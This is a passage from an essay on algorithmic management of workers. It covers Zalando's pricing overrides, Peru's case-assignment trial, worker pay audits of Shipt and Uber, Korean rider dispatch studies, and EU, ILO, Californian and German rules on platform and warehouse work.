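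Blocking deviations raised prices by 30% and profit by 237%, while the number of items sold fell by 65% and revenue by 60%. Profit can rise by such a large percentage when margins are thin, because the starting profit is small. If a shirt costs Zalando $38 and sells for $40, selling 100 makes a profit of $200. Selling only 35 at $52 makes $490.

The overrides did badly partly because category managers set the same discount in every country, while the software could vary it. A manager may know that a style is going out of fashion but still choose a discount that is too large for Spain or Sweden.

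The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all overrides for 13 days, whatever their predicted quality. For products that would have had an override, prices rose by about 14% and revenue fell by 38%, with no significant change in profit. But blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, though not by a statistically significant amount.

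Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should block overrides selectively. The evidence supports this, but category managers sometimes cut prices because they expect too much stock, and a two-week trial could miss the benefit. In the shirt example, the higher price leaves 65 more shirts unsold, which cost the retailer $2,470 to buy. If they go out of fashion, it may have to sell them at a loss months later.

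Zalando clearly benefited from blocking the worst overrides, but its customers paid more. The method also depends on a good measure of success. Zalando could check its forecasts against actual profits. If a delivery company blocked the refusals its software rated least reasonable and judged the result by delivery times, it might block the most useful safety warnings.

### Assigning cases in Peru

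At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, managers distributed legal cases among analysts. In 2023 the agency tried using software instead. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. Each analyst was randomly assigned to receive a list of cases from either a manager or the software. Separately, cases were randomly selected to come with suggested completion dates.

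Analysts with automated lists were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time than the comparison group, which finished about 40% on time. Suggested dates raised the on-time rate by about 4 points, mainly for cases that managers had assigned. Neither change affected fines or the outcome of appeals, so the analysts with managers' lists don't seem to have worked faster by doing worse work.

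Ferreira and Cermeño León found that managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts. The software balanced workloads and considered deadlines, but it had no information about who wrote well or was reliable under pressure. The agency ran the software before hiring 34 of the analysts, so it prepared their lists without knowing their names. These gaps make the result less surprising, and it may not apply to software with better information about staff.

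The automated lists spread work more evenly, which some analysts may have considered fairer, but the agency finished fewer cases on time. It has to close any case that runs past its legal deadline, so a polluter could escape a fine. Suggested dates helped, and managers still chose the analyst. The experiment didn't test software whose assignments managers could override, so it doesn't show whether Amazon should let warehouse managers override its staffing software.

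### Whose objective improved

The results are hard to compare directly because a gain in one column below may be a cost to somebody else.

| Change | What improved | Who gained most clearly | What got worse or failed to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking truckers' false logs | Compliance with hours limits | Regulators and carriers that already complied | Unsafe driving rose and small firms' crashes didn't fall |
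| Learning delivery times from Chinese riders, as reported | Speed | Platforms and customers | Safety of riders and other road users |
| Copying Amazon drivers' routes | Resemblance to experienced drivers' choices | Unknown without a road test | Unknown without a road test |
| Planning for Alibaba packers' box changes | Packing time | Alibaba | Use of box material |
| Blocking Zalando's worst overrides | Profit over 15 days | Zalando | Sales fell and customers paid more |
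| Blocking all of Zalando's overrides | Nothing significant | Nobody clearly | Revenue |
| Replacing managers' case assignments in Peru | Balance of workloads | Possibly analysts | Cases finished on time |

Only the trucking research closely examined danger to the public, and it found a problem that a study of hours violations alone would have missed. Alibaba's and Zalando's experiments were better designed but mainly tested whether the company's own results improved. Neither shows whether a warehouse or delivery company can use workers' deviations to prevent injuries.

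A company could test that by combining the two approaches. It could randomly assign depots to keep their current time limits or use limits based on lawful driving, while holding pay and the number of parcels constant. It could measure the effect on customers by counting late deliveries. To measure safety, it should record every van's speed throughout the shift, even after the driver logs out of the safety app, and count injuries as well as crashes. Speeding is common enough that a difference would appear within weeks, but a difference in crashes might take years to appear.

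## Evidence that workers gather about the systems that manage them

Alibaba and Zalando could test their software because they had records of every package and price. A driver who suspects that an app has started paying less has only their own trips as evidence. Fares vary with traffic, weather and luck, so one bad month is weak evidence of a pay cut. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues write in *FairFare* (2025) that ride-hailing companies often dismiss drivers' screenshots as cherry-picked.

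To produce evidence that outsiders can check, workers with a shared grievance need a question they can answer with records. They then have to collect the records, put them into one format, compare them with what should have happened, and publish the method with the result.

Workers can spend months choosing what to investigate. Members of a drivers' union in Colorado first complained about misleading bonus offers. To study those, drivers would have had to take screenshots, often while driving, of offers that usually expire within 15 to 30 seconds. They settled on the simpler question of how much of each fare the company keeps.

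Workers have three main ways to collect the records.

| Method | What the worker does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Sends pictures of the app's pay history | Doesn't depend on the company's cooperation | Covers only what the app displays |
| Account export | Logs in through an outside service that copies past trips | Quickly gathers years of records | Depends on another company and on continued access |
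| Legal access request | Asks the company for a copy of the data it holds about them | Can include data that the app hides | Slow, and only works where the law gives workers this right |

### Shipt's new pay formula

Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by the American retailer Target, used to pay its shoppers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In early 2020 it began moving them to an unpublished formula that workers called V2. Shipt said the new formula was based on effort, but many shoppers said it paid them less.

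Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe how the shoppers checked their pay. Organizers began by asking colleagues for screenshots and typing each order into a spreadsheet, which took many hours. They then met Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT at the time, through Coworker.org, a nonprofit that supports worker organizing. Calacci built a program that read screenshots sent by text message. The organizers preferred texting to a website because many shoppers didn't own a desktop computer. Shoppers who sent at least ten orders could get a reply comparing their pay with what they would have earned under the old formula.

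That comparison was possible because Shipt had published the old formula. These three orders come from the data.

| Value of the order | Pay under the old formula | Actual pay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $170.03 | $17.75 | $17.75 | None, so Shipt probably used the old formula |
| $187.55 | $19.07 | $14.00 | −$5.07 |
| $317.30 | $28.80 | $25.52 | −$3.28 |

Each order serves as its own comparison, so it doesn't matter whether shoppers took different kinds of orders after the change. Misread screenshots were a bigger danger, because the program sometimes read a $16 payment as $6, which would look like a pay cut under V2. Calacci and Pentland therefore dropped orders whose pay and tip didn't add up to the recorded total. They also excluded very large orders and anyone who had sent fewer than ten, which left 5,271 orders from 140 workers.

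Under V2, the average shopper earned 57 cents more per order than the old formula would have paid. But about 41% of shoppers earned less, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people tended to lose week after week.

Coworker.org published early results on Shipt's pay algorithm in October 2020, in *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, using 6,503 records from 213 shoppers. Shipt replied that average base pay had stayed consistent overall. In Gizmodo's *Shipt’s ‘Effort-Based’ Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*, its spokesperson Molly Snyder added that the new model better reflected driving time, busy periods and the number of products. Many shoppers had taken a pay cut, as they claimed, even though Shipt was right about the average.

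Coworker.org's report treats the consistent losses as a mystery, because random errors in estimating effort should have affected all shoppers about equally. Even a formula that measured effort perfectly could have produced consistent losers, because a shopper who mostly delivered expensive, light orders would earn less every week once Shipt stopped paying by value. The researchers couldn't tell a fair formula from a faulty one without the number of items and the driving time for each order, which they didn't have. Shipt presumably had both, since it said its formula used them.

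The 41% may also be too high for Shipt's whole workforce, because shoppers who had lost money had more reason to send screenshots. If they were twice as likely to send them, about 26% of all shoppers would have lost money, which is still a lot of people with a pay cut that Shipt hadn't announced.

The estimates of hourly pay are rougher. Calacci and Pentland found that 35% of shifts paid less than the state's minimum wage, but they left out tips, which averaged more than $10 an order. They also measured each shift from the first delivery to the last. This lowers the hourly pay estimates by counting breaks as work, but raises them by leaving out the time spent shopping for the first order.

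No regulator or auditor seems to have found this before the shoppers did. Shipt could easily have made the same comparison using every order. The shoppers used the results in a campaign to bring back the old formula, which included a three-day work stoppage and protests outside the headquarters of Target and Shipt. Neither the press coverage nor the later paper reports that Shipt brought it back.

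### Uber's pay and prices in Britain

British Uber drivers once knew what share of each fare the company took, which was 20% at first and later 25%. In London in February 2023, Uber began introducing "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately. Passengers' fares also disappeared from drivers' weekly reports, and Uber barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

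The missing fares were still in Uber's records. Under data protection law in Britain and the EU, people can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit, makes these requests for drivers who authorize it to. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used the replies to study 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

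Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. The files had no trip numbers linking payments to journeys, so the researchers matched them by time. They removed names and other identifying details before pooling the data. They also worked with 15 drivers to decide what to measure, and the drivers wanted to know about unpaid waiting as well as Uber's share. One pointed out that it costs Uber nothing to have every driver on the road at once.

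How far pay fell depends on whether waiting counts as work. Average pay for all the time drivers were logged in and available fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. For only the time spent driving to passengers and carrying them, the measure Uber prefers, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91. All these figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. Among the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more.

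Uber told the BBC that its share of fares had been stable for many years. Its average share per trip was still 25%, although it now took more than half of some fares and lost money on others. But the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. This amount could rise while the average share stayed the same because Uber took larger shares of the more expensive fares.

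| | Fare | Uber's cut at a fixed 25% | Uber's cut when the share varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | £10 | £2.50 | £1 (10%) |
| Long trip | £40 | £10 | £16 (40%) |
| Both trips | £50 | £12.50 | £17 |
| Average of the two percentages | | 25% | 25% |

The average percentage is a poor measure of how the money is divided, because it gives a £10 trip the same weight as a £40 one. But inflation may account for part of the 38%, since Binns and colleagues mention adjusting the pay figures for inflation but not this figure. They also lacked data on Uber's share for the year just before dynamic pricing, because Uber had changed what one of the data columns contained.

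Pay also became harder to predict, at least for a while. A statistical model trained on trips from 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. A model trained on 2022 predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average every time. But a model trained on 2023 explained 89% of the variation in 2024, so pay under the new system did follow a pattern. A driver would have more trouble finding it than researchers with pooled data and more than 60 variables for each trip.

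The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Drivers thought Uber had recruited thousands of new people, which could by itself have lengthened the wait for jobs. The 258 volunteers are also a tiny part of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to sign up. The new pricing more clearly caused the changes in how Uber divides fares, because the split was fixed under the old system.

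Before the study, British courts had ruled that time spent available for work counts as working time, and journalists had reported individual trips on which Uber took a large cut. But nobody outside the company seems to have measured that time or Uber's cut across years of trips. Uber began showing drivers its average weekly share in December 2024, before the study came out, but still didn't show its share of each trip. Worker Info Exchange has since used the study's results to ask city governments for better public data on ride-hailing.

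### What access requests can and can't do

A company that answers an access request supplies its own records, so it cannot easily claim that they were made up. But Binns and colleagues found that getting an answer often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. The answers also contain only what the company chose to record. In a 2021 court case, Uber said that drivers might not be able to get their full location history because of passengers' privacy. Calacci and Pentland point out that drivers could have recorded that history on their own phones.

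The same data can help in an individual worker's dispute. Worker Info Exchange compared a driver's location history with activity on the driver's devices to challenge a deactivation by Uber. *FareShare* (2025) presents a tool that helps labor organizers estimate the wages drivers lose when a platform wrongly deactivates them. The paper cites research from Washington State that found platforms reversed 80% of the deactivations drivers appealed.

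The company reverses four out of five deactivations that drivers appeal. Its check is therefore failing badly for those drivers, and each reversal gives the company a documented error to learn from. But the reversal rate doesn't show that deactivations are largely arbitrary, as *FareShare* suggests, because drivers with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If only one deactivated driver in ten appealed, the reversals would prove mistakes in 8% of all deactivations, and the rest would remain unknown.

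### FairFare in Colorado

The Colorado union backed a ride-hailing transparency bill in 2023, but it failed. Some organizers thought lawmakers had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The union therefore worked with Calacci and colleagues on FairFare, a website that collects drivers' trip records and calculates Uber's share of the fare, called its "take rate".

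The researchers first planned to have passengers scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Drivers warned that Uber could deactivate them if a passenger complained. The team switched to Argyle, a company that copies pay records from gig workers' accounts with their permission. Two researchers, one of them an Uber driver, took test rides together and confirmed that Argyle's figures matched what the app showed each of them. FairFare covered only Uber because Argyle's data for Lyft didn't include passengers' prices.

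The union recruited 45 drivers by email, in WhatsApp groups and at the airport, and they contributed records of 76,625 trips going back to 2017. On average, passengers paid $24.71, including a $2.82 tip, and Uber's fee was $7.44. Calacci and colleagues report an average take rate of 30%, but dividing the average fee by the average fare without the tip gives 34%. The figures probably differ because the 30% is an average of each trip's percentage, like the figure Uber defended in Britain. However, the researchers left out trips on which Uber's fee was negative, such as when a passenger had a discount, which makes the company's share look larger.

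Before seeing their results, drivers in the union guessed that Uber took 55%, but the actual figure for them was 33%. They thought 21% would be fair. By the time Colorado's lawmakers took up a new bill, Uber's share had fallen from a peak of about 44% in 2021 and 2022 to about 24% in 2024. That trend would have given little support to a campaigner's claim that things were getting worse.

The new bill became law in June 2024. From February 2025, it requires companies to show drivers and passengers what the passenger paid and what the driver received. It doesn't limit the take rate or set minimum pay. The organizers said FairFare had helped them negotiate and influenced the bill's wording, and they valued examples of individual trips on which Uber took 80% or more of the fare. But this evidence comes from interviews with only two organizers, who hoped to keep working with the researchers. Calacci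 and colleagues acknowledge the likely bias and say they can't trace any phrase in the law to their data.

Regulators in Colorado don't appear to have had these figures. New York and Chicago require companies to release trip data, but Calacci and colleagues consider it too limited for monitoring how platforms treat drivers. By late November 2024, more than 500 drivers across the United States had contributed over 800,000 trips to FairFare. Some drivers refused even after organizers asked repeatedly. They had reason to be careful, since trip times and places can identify a driver, and a court could order the researchers or Argyle to hand over records.

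### Apps that calculate offers

Some drivers want information before they accept a job, rather than a report months later. Between them, apps such as StopClub, UberCheats, Maxymo and Mystro calculate what work pays, look for underpayments and filter trips.

The arithmetic is simple, but drivers have only seconds to do it. If driving costs 60 cents a mile, a $12 offer that takes 10 miles and 35 minutes leaves $6 after costs, or about $10 an hour. An $8 offer that takes three miles and 15 minutes leaves $6.20, or nearly $25 an hour. A driver who compares only the dollar amounts offered will choose the worse one. A filter could prevent that without making the driver calculate at the wheel.

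These apps help individual drivers but don't produce public evidence unless somebody pools their records. They can also make refusals harder to interpret, because many drivers may be using a filter's default setting rather than a threshold that drivers have argued for, such as #DeclineNow's $7 minimum.

The apps and audits also depend on what platforms let drivers see. Calacci and colleagues warn that a company whose data is available, as Uber's was through Argyle, may respond by restricting access. It may also press for laws that force its competitors to disclose as much as it does.

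### Testing automated dispatch with a riders' union

While pay audits examine what a company has already done, in *Algorithm As Boss Or Coworker* Nakyung Kyung of the National University of Singapore describes an experiment in which members of a delivery riders' union tried different kinds of dispatch. Kyung doesn't name the union, saying only that it was one of the largest of its kind in Asia. It was probably South Korea's Rider Union, since Kyung has also studied riders for Baemin, the country's largest food delivery app.

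The union had been arguing with Baemin over automated dispatch since at least 2020. Asia Business Daily reported that the union called the system a trick to force riders to take orders nobody wanted. Woowa Brothers, which runs Baemin, replied that headquarters could not easily interfere with the system and that riders were free to refuse it.

Kyung randomly assigned riders to three groups. One had to follow the software's assignments, another chose from a list the software recommended, and the third worked without it. Riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than those who had to follow assignments, but made more profit relative to the distance they traveled. They also felt more skilled and independent than riders in the other two groups.

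Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the pay audits. But all the riders were active union members, who may be unusually good at choosing orders or keen to show that they are. Profit per mile can also rise while hourly earnings fall. A rider who makes $12 in an hour over eight miles earns $1.50 a mile, and one who makes $10 in an hour over five miles earns $2 a mile. The second rider saves fuel and effort but earns less that hour.

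Nothing suggests that a regulator had tested this before the union did. The researchers presented the results at a legislative policy seminar in the country where they ran the experiment, but Kyung reports no change in the law or the app.

The test measured profit and delivery time, but didn't show which kind of dispatch is safer. A later study by Kyung used Woowa Brothers' own driving and accident records. It found that riders who used automated dispatch were less likely to have an accident than those who didn't, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baemin's 'AI Recommended Dispatch' Reduces Rider Accident Probability by 27.8%*. This is plausible, because picking orders from a screen can distract a rider in traffic. But if riders could choose whether to use the system, the more careful ones may have chosen it.

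Woowa Brothers has also publicized a more dramatic result for new riders, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Accident Risk Reduced by 130% After Introduction of AI Recommended Dispatch*. No risk can fall by more than 100%. If the figure means that the risk was 130% higher without the system, the system reduced it by about 57%, which would still be a large improvement.

*Labour ministry study links delivery app algorithms to increased accident risks* (Hwang, 2026) reports on a study commissioned by South Korea's government. The study linked speeding, running traffic signals and near misses to bonuses for finishing a set number of deliveries in a fixed time and to penalties for rejecting jobs. Riders under more pressure to meet targets behaved less safely. The correlation could partly reflect riders who need money badly and would hurry anyway.

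If both findings hold, software that chooses the next order could make riding safer while the penalty for refusing that order makes it more dangerous. The strength of Woowa Brothers' reply that riders may refuse would then depend on the penalty for refusing.

A union would find it hard to test this on its own. Riders can photograph their payment for every delivery, but most deliveries don't involve an accident. A small group would therefore have too few accidents to compare, as in the American trucking trials, whereas the company already has the accident records.

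## Laws, bargaining and confidential reporting

Laws and collective agreements can force a company to share records that workers can't collect themselves, such as accident data, and a few can force it to change its software. Workers' knowledge is most likely to lead to a correction if an institution hears from them, protects them from punishment, takes their concerns to the people who set the software's targets, and makes those people reply.

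### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is meant to do all four. It covers companies such as Glovo and Uber that organize work through an app or website and use software to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

| What workers need | What platforms must do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| To be heard | Evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved | The evaluation looks at decisions about individuals, so it could overlook a bad target |
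| Protection | Not punish anyone for complaining, and provide a private channel for workers to talk to each other and to their representatives | Workers who admit to a workaround get no immunity for it |
| Access to the people who set targets | Consult workers' representatives before introducing the software or changing it substantially | Representatives can object but have no veto |
| A reply | Answer a request to review a decision in writing within two weeks | The reply concerns one person's case |

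Platforms must tell workers which main parameters their software uses and how much each one counts. Under this rule, Glovo's couriers in Florence would have learned that no-shows made up only 5% of their score without waiting for inspectors to publish the figure. Platforms must also send a worker's data directly to a third party on request, which could spare groups that audit pay much of the trouble Worker Info Exchange had getting Uber's records.

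The Directive rules out the argument by Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, that its excellence score needed no impact assessment. It classifies this kind of processing as high-risk, so platforms have to assess its impact, ask workers for their views and give the result to workers' representatives. A courier who is consulted could point out that the score treats a dead phone as a no-show.

Disclosure also makes gaming easier, because couriers who know the weights can concentrate on the heaviest one. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, notes that an older EU law on online marketplaces lets companies withhold ranking details that would help people game the system. The risk of gaming is a sensible reason to keep a fraud check secret, but a poor reason to hide how a platform decides who can work on Saturday night, because couriers can't report that the weights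 are wrong if they can't see them.

Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact person who can discuss it. The worker can ask for a review. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing or abandoning the software.

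Because the Directive requires platforms to prevent repeat errors, one courier's complaint could lead the platform to a fault that affects many others. Suppose a faulty face check locks out 300 couriers in a month and 30 of them ask for a review. Reviewers who treat each case separately could restore 30 accounts and leave the fault in place. The Directive gives the platform a legal reason to find out what the 30 cases have in common, but someone still has to compare them.

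Algorithms may often deactivate workers by mistake. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

Reviews work badly when there is no single decision to challenge. Wang describes freelancers on Taskrabbit and Upwork whose invitations from clients dwindle. The cause could be a change in the ranking, weaker demand or clients' own choices. A courier who gets worse offers after refusing dangerous routes would have the same difficulty. Wang suggests dated records that link changes in ranking to the work available at the time, which would at least give a reviewer something to check.

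### Safety rules for employees only

The Directive's safety rules apply most directly to misaligned objectives. Platforms must assess whether their software creates risks of accidents or of physical or psychological harm, and consult workers about those risks. They must also provide effective channels for reporting safety problems, and may not use the software in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers. A platform would struggle to defend under these rules a delivery time that riders can meet only by running red lights.

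But these rules protect only people with an employment relationship, whereas the disclosure rules also cover the self-employed. A self-employed courier can find out how the app penalizes lateness, but the Directive doesn't require the platform to check that the time limit is safe for that courier. The Directive does make employee status easier to claim. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes employment and the platform has to prove otherwise. Couriers may still have to go to court for the presumption to be applied.

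The penalties are uneven too. Platforms that break the rules on personal data, disclosure or review can be fined up to the maximum in EU data protection law, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country sets its own penalties for breaches of the safety rules. A platform could therefore face a much larger penalty for failing to explain a time limit than for setting a dangerous one.

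Employees' representatives can bring in an expert when they need one to assess a new system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for the expert. This could matter a great deal, because a rider who knows that a route is impossible may not know which part of the software caused the problem.

The Directive also bars platforms from processing personal data to predict whether people will organize or strike, and from reading messages in the private channel. Such rules would reassure workers who suspect that their employer uses their feedback to score union risk, as at Amazon's warehouses. But the Directive does not cover ordinary warehouse employers, and a score for a whole building might not involve personal data.

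### After the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, reported for EUobserver the next day that all but four had missed the deadline. Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three, the same countries without Lithuania. Either Lithuania finished at the last moment or Simet and Bacciarelli overlooked it.

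Among the countries that have not fully implemented the Directive, Malta and Cyprus already have laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have implemented some of the provisions, Haász reports. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions also warned that some governments planned to weaken existing labor laws, although under its own terms the Directive does not justify reducing workers' existing protection.

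A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country has put it into national law, so a courier in Berlin can't yet rely on the two-week deadline for a review. The European Commission can start proceedings against late governments by sending a letter of formal notice. In September 2026 it gave countries that had missed deadlines for other directives two months to respond, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Fines can follow, but they usually take years and go to the EU budget rather than to couriers.

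Regulators can still fine platforms heavily under older laws. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, although the Netherlands had not implemented the Directive.

### Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna

Deliveroo's Italian riders used to book shifts much as Glovo's couriers did, with higher-ranked riders choosing first. Riders who missed a booked shift without canceling at least 24 hours ahead could drop in the ranking. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system unlawfully reduced access to work for riders who had been absent because they were sick or on strike.

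Deliveroo's software treated strikers like anyone else who failed to turn up. The court considered this indirect discrimination, because a neutral rule put people who exercised a legal right at a disadvantage. The company already made exceptions for some accidents and for faults in the app, so it could evidently take the reason for an absence into account.

The ranking used attendance as a proxy for reliability and did not account for why a rider was absent. Checking its arithmetic would not have revealed this fault. Unions brought the case, so no individual rider had to sue the company that controlled their shifts. They won damages and a precedent, but Deliveroo had dropped the booking system before the court ruled, so the decision came too late to correct the ranking.

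### The AI Act and ordinary employers

Warehouse staff and content moderators usually work for ordinary employers, so they have to rely on more general laws. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* describes a mismatch in which workers under similar software get different safeguards depending on who hires them. The general laws include EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A company may be able to avoid that restriction by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends.

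The EU's AI Act bans employers from using AI to recognize workers' emotions or to infer from biometric data whether they belong to a union (CDT, 2025). Both bans have applied since February 2025, and the ban on emotion recognition has exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

Most of the software described so far would instead fall under the Act's "high-risk" rules, which cover AI that recruits workers, allocates tasks based on their behavior or evaluates their performance. These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. One reason was that technical standards weren't ready.

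Once the rules apply, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. Workers will be able to ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national authority, which takes complaints into account in its surveillance, according to *Obligations regarding other AI systems* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Taking a complaint into account doesn't require the authority to reply, so a picker who complains about an impossible rate might never learn whether an inspector looked at it.

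The Act also gives workers no general right to have a person reconsider a decision. An explanation might tell a stower that 48 minutes of idle time led to a warning, which the stower already knows. The stower needs someone who can ask why a trip to the toilet counts as idle time.

### Warehouse quota laws

California's warehouse quota law, in force since January 2022, directly regulates the pace of work. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must give each worker a written description of every quota, including the penalty for missing it. A quota may not prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety law, and toilet time includes the walk there and back.

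Workers who believe a quota has broken these rules can ask for a copy of the quota and for 90 days of their own speed data. The employer has 21 days to answer. If the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of the worker's first request in a year, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to show that it had another reason.

The data can reveal that a quota leaves time for toilet breaks only to workers who exceed it, which may not be obvious from the quota alone. Suppose a target of 300 items an hour applies to nine working hours, so a picker has to handle 2,700 items. A picker who averages 320 an hour while picking needs about 8 hours and 26 minutes, which leaves 34 minutes for the toilet and for faulty scanners. A picker who averages 300 an hour has no time left.

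In June 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million over two warehouses near Los Angeles for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas. The commissioner counted 59,017 violations, so the fine came to $100 for each. Amazon said it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their colleagues, and it appealed. The commissioner considered this comparison exactly the sort of system that the law was meant to address. That seems right to me

 
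as a matter of substance, since a worker who doesn't know how fast colleagues are going needs the information even more than one with a fixed number.

New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act took effect in June 2023 and closely follows California's law. A second New York law, in force since June 2025, requires covered warehouses to have a program for reducing musculoskeletal injuries, including an ergonomic assessment of the jobs. An assessor who measures how people lift could find that a quota is dangerous even if every worker is too frightened to ask for data.

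The quota laws require employers to answer workers who ask about their quotas, and they give those workers reasonable protection. They don't set a safe pace or make employers justify their targets. The federal version the Senate report proposed would have the same gap unless it also required companies to disclose research like Project Soteria's.

### The ILO's new convention

Workers in most countries are not covered by an EU directive or a quota law. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labor standards, adopted its first binding standards for platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Bot Populi reports that the American government voted against the standards and India's abstained.

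The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers platform workers whether or not they are employees, though countries can exclude limited categories. Platforms would have to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. Workers could ask for a written explanation of a significant decision against them, and for a review if the platform withheld pay or closed their account. Unlike the EU Directive, the Convention sets no fixed deadline for the platform's answer.

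Its most useful provision for safety may be the right to leave a job that a worker reasonably believes poses an imminent and serious danger, "without suffering undue consequences". The worker must tell the platform without delay, so a refusal would come with a reason and be much easier to interpret than a declined offer in a database. In Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers said they accepted unsafe rides for fear that refusing would lower their ratings, which suggests that this protection is needed.

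The right applies more easily to an obvious hazard, such as an icy staircase, than to delivery times that make a rider hurry a little on every trip. No single trip may look imminently dangerous, even if the risk adds up to a serious one over a year. The Convention also requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and companies could cite this to argue against disclosing how they set time limits.

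Wang found that no country had ratified the Convention by early November 2026. It takes effect 12 months after the second ratification, so it can't come into force before November 2027. The ILO had also planned a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance, but negotiators ran out of time.

### Works councils and technology agreements

German employees can stop their employer from introducing a monitoring system if they have a works council, which the staff of a workplace elect to represent them. The employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces or uses technology that can monitor behavior or performance. German courts apply this rule to software that can monitor people even if the employer bought it for another purpose.

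The employer and the works council normally negotiate a written agreement about what data the system collects, who can see it and whether managers can use it for discipline. If they can't agree, either side can call in a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision then replaces the agreement. An employer that uses the system before there is an agreement or a decision risks a court order to switch it off. Council members have strong protection against dismissal.

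On paper this satisfies all four conditions before the software has hurt anybody. A works council could ask for a trial at one depot, or for a rule that time on a broken scanner doesn't count. But fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces has a council. Large workplaces are much more likely to have one, so roughly two in five private-sector workers work somewhere with a council. Employees have to set up the council themselves, and couriers who rarely meet or are self-employed are badly placed to do that.

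Technology agreements can cover more than one workplace. Norwegian unions and employers signed a national agreement on computer systems in 1975, which let workers choose "data shop stewards" to examine new technology on their behalf. Belgium has had a national agreement since 1983 that requires consultation when new technology has significant collective consequences, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Europe Deferred Its Workplace-AI Rules to 2027* (2026). Postponing the AI Act does not remove such duties. Consultation is weaker than Germany's system because an employer can consult workers and still install the software over their objections.

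Research shows that bargaining changes workplace technology, but there is less evidence on whether it corrects bad targets. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) compared German workplaces with and without works councils. Those with councils had less digital technology on average, but councils encouraged its use where many employees did physically demanding work, which suggests that they don't simply resist new technology. Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023) found that worker representatives in digitalized service work in Germany and Norway had negotiated limits on algorithmic management, helped by bargaining rights and data protection law.

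Neither study tests whether a works council notices a misaligned objective sooner than a company would on its own. Councils might help hide one if members know that colleagues depend on a trick and prefer not to expose it. A more informative study would compare injury rates before and after agreements on work pace, using similar workplaces without agreements as controls.

### Ten-minute deliveries in India

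Indian delivery workers had no such rights when they opposed the ten-minute grocery delivery that several apps promised. Unions of app-based workers called strikes for 25 and 31 December 2025, and one of their demands was an end to ten-minute delivery, which they said endangered riders.

In January 2026 India's labor minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, urged the companies to drop the promise. Blinkit, one of the biggest, then removed it from its advertising, and Indian news reports said that its competitors had agreed to follow. The strikes probably worked by attracting the government's attention rather than by stopping deliveries, since Blinkit's parent company reported record orders on New Year's Eve.

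Dropping a slogan may not change the software. Deepinder Goyal, who ran the parent company, had argued that short distances made fast delivery possible. By his figures, workers packed an order in two and a half minutes and the rider covered just under two kilometers in about eight minutes, an average of 15 kilometers an hour. That average is not reckless, but individual trips could still be dangerous. A rider with four kilometers to cover in the same eight minutes would need to average 30 kilometers an hour, including stops at traffic lights and time spent finding the door.

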